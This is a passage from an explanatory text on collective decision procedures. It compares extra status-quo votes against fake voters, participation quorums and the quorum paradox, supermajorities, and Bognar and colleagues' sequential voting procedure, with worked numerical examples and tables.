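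In *New Forms of Democracy*, Gersbach (2022) concedes that zero turnout in the second round is a very strong prediction. The experiments with polls suggest that some people would still vote, since about half of those who expected an easy win voted anyway. People who expected to lose voted much less, so the extra votes would probably widen the lead. A wider lead would help the majority if the first round had identified it correctly, but would otherwise reinforce the mistake.

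### Extra votes for the status quo

Random selection does not protect against fake voters, because the lottery picks them too. Adding votes for the status quo, as Meir and colleagues propose, does help if there aren't too many fake and absent voters. Even then, the organiser has to choose how many votes to add.

Suppose an electorate has 100 members. Ten are fake, 30 are honest but don't vote, and 60 are honest and vote. A tie preserves the status quo. The table shows how many of the 60 honest voters must favour a change for it to pass.

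| Extra votes for the status quo | Honest votes needed if the fakes support the change | Honest votes needed if the fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 31 | 41 |
| 20 | 36 | 46 |
| 40 | 46 | 56 |

Without extra votes, fake voters can pass a change that only 26 of the 60 honest voters want. Ten extra votes raise the requirement to 31, a majority of the honest voters. This is enough if the absent people have similar preferences to those who vote. If all 30 absent people might oppose the change, 40 extra votes are needed to ensure that it passes only with the support of at least 46 honest members, a majority of all 90.

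The last column shows how this protection also makes it harder for honest voters to pass a change. With 40 extra votes, a change that 55 of the 60 honest voters support still fails if the fakes oppose it. With 50, it would fail even if all 60 supported it.

Suppose a share σ of the electorate is fake and a share μ is honest but absent. The extra votes must amount to at least σ + μ of the electorate to block every unwanted change, but less than 1 − 2σ − μ for united honest voters to be able to pass a change. Both limits can be met only if 3σ + 2μ is below 1, the condition mentioned earlier. Meir and colleagues give two examples that they say qualify, one with 20 percent fakes and 20 percent absent, the other with 10 and 35 percent. In both, 3σ + 2μ is exactly 1, so their own theorem rules these examples out.

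When all honest members vote, the rule tolerates any share of fakes below one third, a limit that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) also reports. Absent voters who delegate to like-minded proxies count as present for this purpose. Random delegation would not have the same effect, because some votes would go to the fakes.

The rule protects only against unwanted change. In the opening example, a minority wanted to block a software upgrade, and extra votes for the existing software would help that minority. The organiser also needs to estimate the number of fakes and must consider how the rule affects turnout, since Meir and colleagues take turnout as given. If the organiser fixes the number of extra votes in advance, the existing option gets a head start, which can discourage people from voting.

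### Quorums and supermajorities

An organiser can add votes in proportion to the number cast instead of giving a fixed head start, which is the same as requiring a supermajority. In the example, adding 40 votes to the 70 cast means a change needs more than 55 of the 70, or about 79 percent.

A supermajority requirement makes it harder for a minority to force a change through but easier for a minority to block one. At a voting cost of 0.05, 64 determined opponents are enough to defeat any number of well-behaving agents under simple majority rule. If a change needs two thirds of the votes, 33 are enough to block it, because its supporters need twice as many votes as its opponents, but it takes 128 to force a change through. A two-thirds rule also prevents a holder with 53 percent of the votes from passing a change alone, but lets anyone with more than a third of the votes block one.

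A participation quorum makes a vote valid only if enough people take part. It is meant to stop a small, unrepresentative group from deciding for everyone, but it can reward opponents of a change for staying away. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible and the quorum is 500. If 450 people vote for a change and 300 against, the change passes. If the 300 opponents stay at home, only 450 people vote, and the change fails.

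An opponent's vote can even cause the change to pass. With 450 votes in favour and 49 against, turnout is one vote short of the quorum. A fiftieth vote against makes the result valid, and the change passes by 450 to 50.

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models groups that mobilise their supporters, and finds that a quorum can reduce expected turnout from above the required level to below it. The paper calls this the quorum paradox. It also finds that a quorum doesn't always favour the status quo. Opponents of a change take a risk if they boycott the vote, because the change passes easily if its supporters reach the quorum on their own.

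Herrera and Mattozzi advise setting the quorum below half of the desired turnout. For example, if the two sides are equally strong and 60 percent of people would vote, each side contributes 30 percentage points. The supporters of the change can then reach any quorum below 30 percent by themselves, so their opponents gain nothing by staying at home.

*Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (2013) reports that, in the laboratory, quorums lowered overall participation and made complete boycotts by supporters of the status quo much more likely.

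An organiser can remove opponents' incentive to stay away by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour of a change, because votes against it then never help it pass. If others stay at home, a determined minority that wants the change can pass it only if it is large enough to meet the requirement on its own. The requirement can still block a popular change when few people vote.

### Voting in sequence

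All of these procedures ask many people to vote at the same time, so some of them bear the cost of voting after the result is already clear. Bognar, Börgers and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2015), in *An optimal voting procedure when voting is costly*, look for the procedure that gives a group the highest total welfare when voting costs are known. If each person is equally likely to favour either alternative, the following procedure is best:

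1. The organiser names one alternative as the default.
2. People decide one at a time whether to object, starting with those who have the lowest voting costs. Silence is free and counts as a vote for the default.
3. Voting stops once one side's lead is large enough. The required lead falls as fewer people remain.

A department head who announces a plan and adopts it unless a majority objects already uses part of this procedure.

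The paper's main example has ten people. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and objecting lowers a person's payoff by 0.3. Voting stops at a lead of three when five people are left to ask, and at a lead of two when four are left. The remaining people could still overturn such a lead, but this is too unlikely to make asking them worthwhile.

| Procedure | Expected total welfare | Probability that the realised majority loses |
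|---|---|---|
| All ten must vote and pay the cost | −0.54 | 0 |
| Seven people decide at the same time whether to object | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| People decide in sequence, with early stopping | 1.43 | 0.04 |

The paper gives the two positive welfare figures, though it prints 1.44 instead of 1.43, and the other numbers follow from its model. The best simultaneous procedure asks seven people. The sequential procedure asks 5.8 people on average and still makes fewer mistakes, because it stops early when opinion is lopsided and continues when opinion is closely divided. Compulsory voting burdens voters so much here that the group would do better to toss a coin.

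Bognar and colleagues prove that people have an incentive to follow this procedure if both alternatives are equally likely to be favoured. When A is the likely favourite, it has to be the default, because fewer people then need to object. But people who prefer B may not find it worthwhile to object, even when doing so would benefit the group.

In one of the paper's examples, three people each favour A with probability 0.75. The first objects, and the second also opposes A. A second objection would settle the vote against A, while silence would leave the decision to the third person, who probably favours A. The second person stays silent because they would gain 1.5 from objecting but lose 1.6. The group as a whole would have gained 0.35 from the objection, counting the effects on the other two. In about 65 percent of a large random set of examples, people had the right incentives throughout.

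When one alternative is a strong enough favourite, the best procedure is to adopt it without a vote. Bognar and colleagues find that this holds for a group of ten if each person favours alternative A with probability 0.68 and objecting costs 0.3. The alternative favoured by the ex-ante majority is then certain to win, but someone has to know which alternative that is.

Counting silence as support would also stop a determined minority from blocking a popular software upgrade. But it would let a harmful proposal pass if nobody bothered to object.

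Sequential voting suits small groups better than national electorates because it requires people to follow the count without effort or expense and the organiser to know how burdensome voting is for each person. It may also be unfair. In the laboratory experiments in *Efficiency, Equity and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, sequential voting produced more efficient results on average than simultaneous voting, but later voters benefited at the expense of earlier ones.

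### Choosing a procedure

Concentrated votes require a different remedy from low turnout. Random sampling can restore equal influence if it selects verified people and gives each of them one vote. If it selects units of currency instead, someone who holds 53 percent of the currency can expect 53 percent of the places in the sample. A limit on votes per proxy helps when the concentration comes from delegation, but not when one person owns most of the votes.

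| Threat | Suitable procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low turnout | A compulsory random sample, or assessment voting if everyone must keep the right to vote | Fails if certain kinds of people ignore the summons |
| A determined minority that wants to block a change | A compulsory random sample | Everyone outside the sample loses their vote |
| A determined minority that wants to force a change through | A compulsory random sample or a supermajority requirement | A supermajority requirement makes good changes easier to block |
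| Fake voters | Extra votes for the status quo, or the equivalent supermajority | Works only if fewer than a third of voters are fake, and fewer still if honest people are absent |
| Concentrated votes | A random sample with one vote per verified person, or a limit on votes per proxy | Fails if one person can create many identities |
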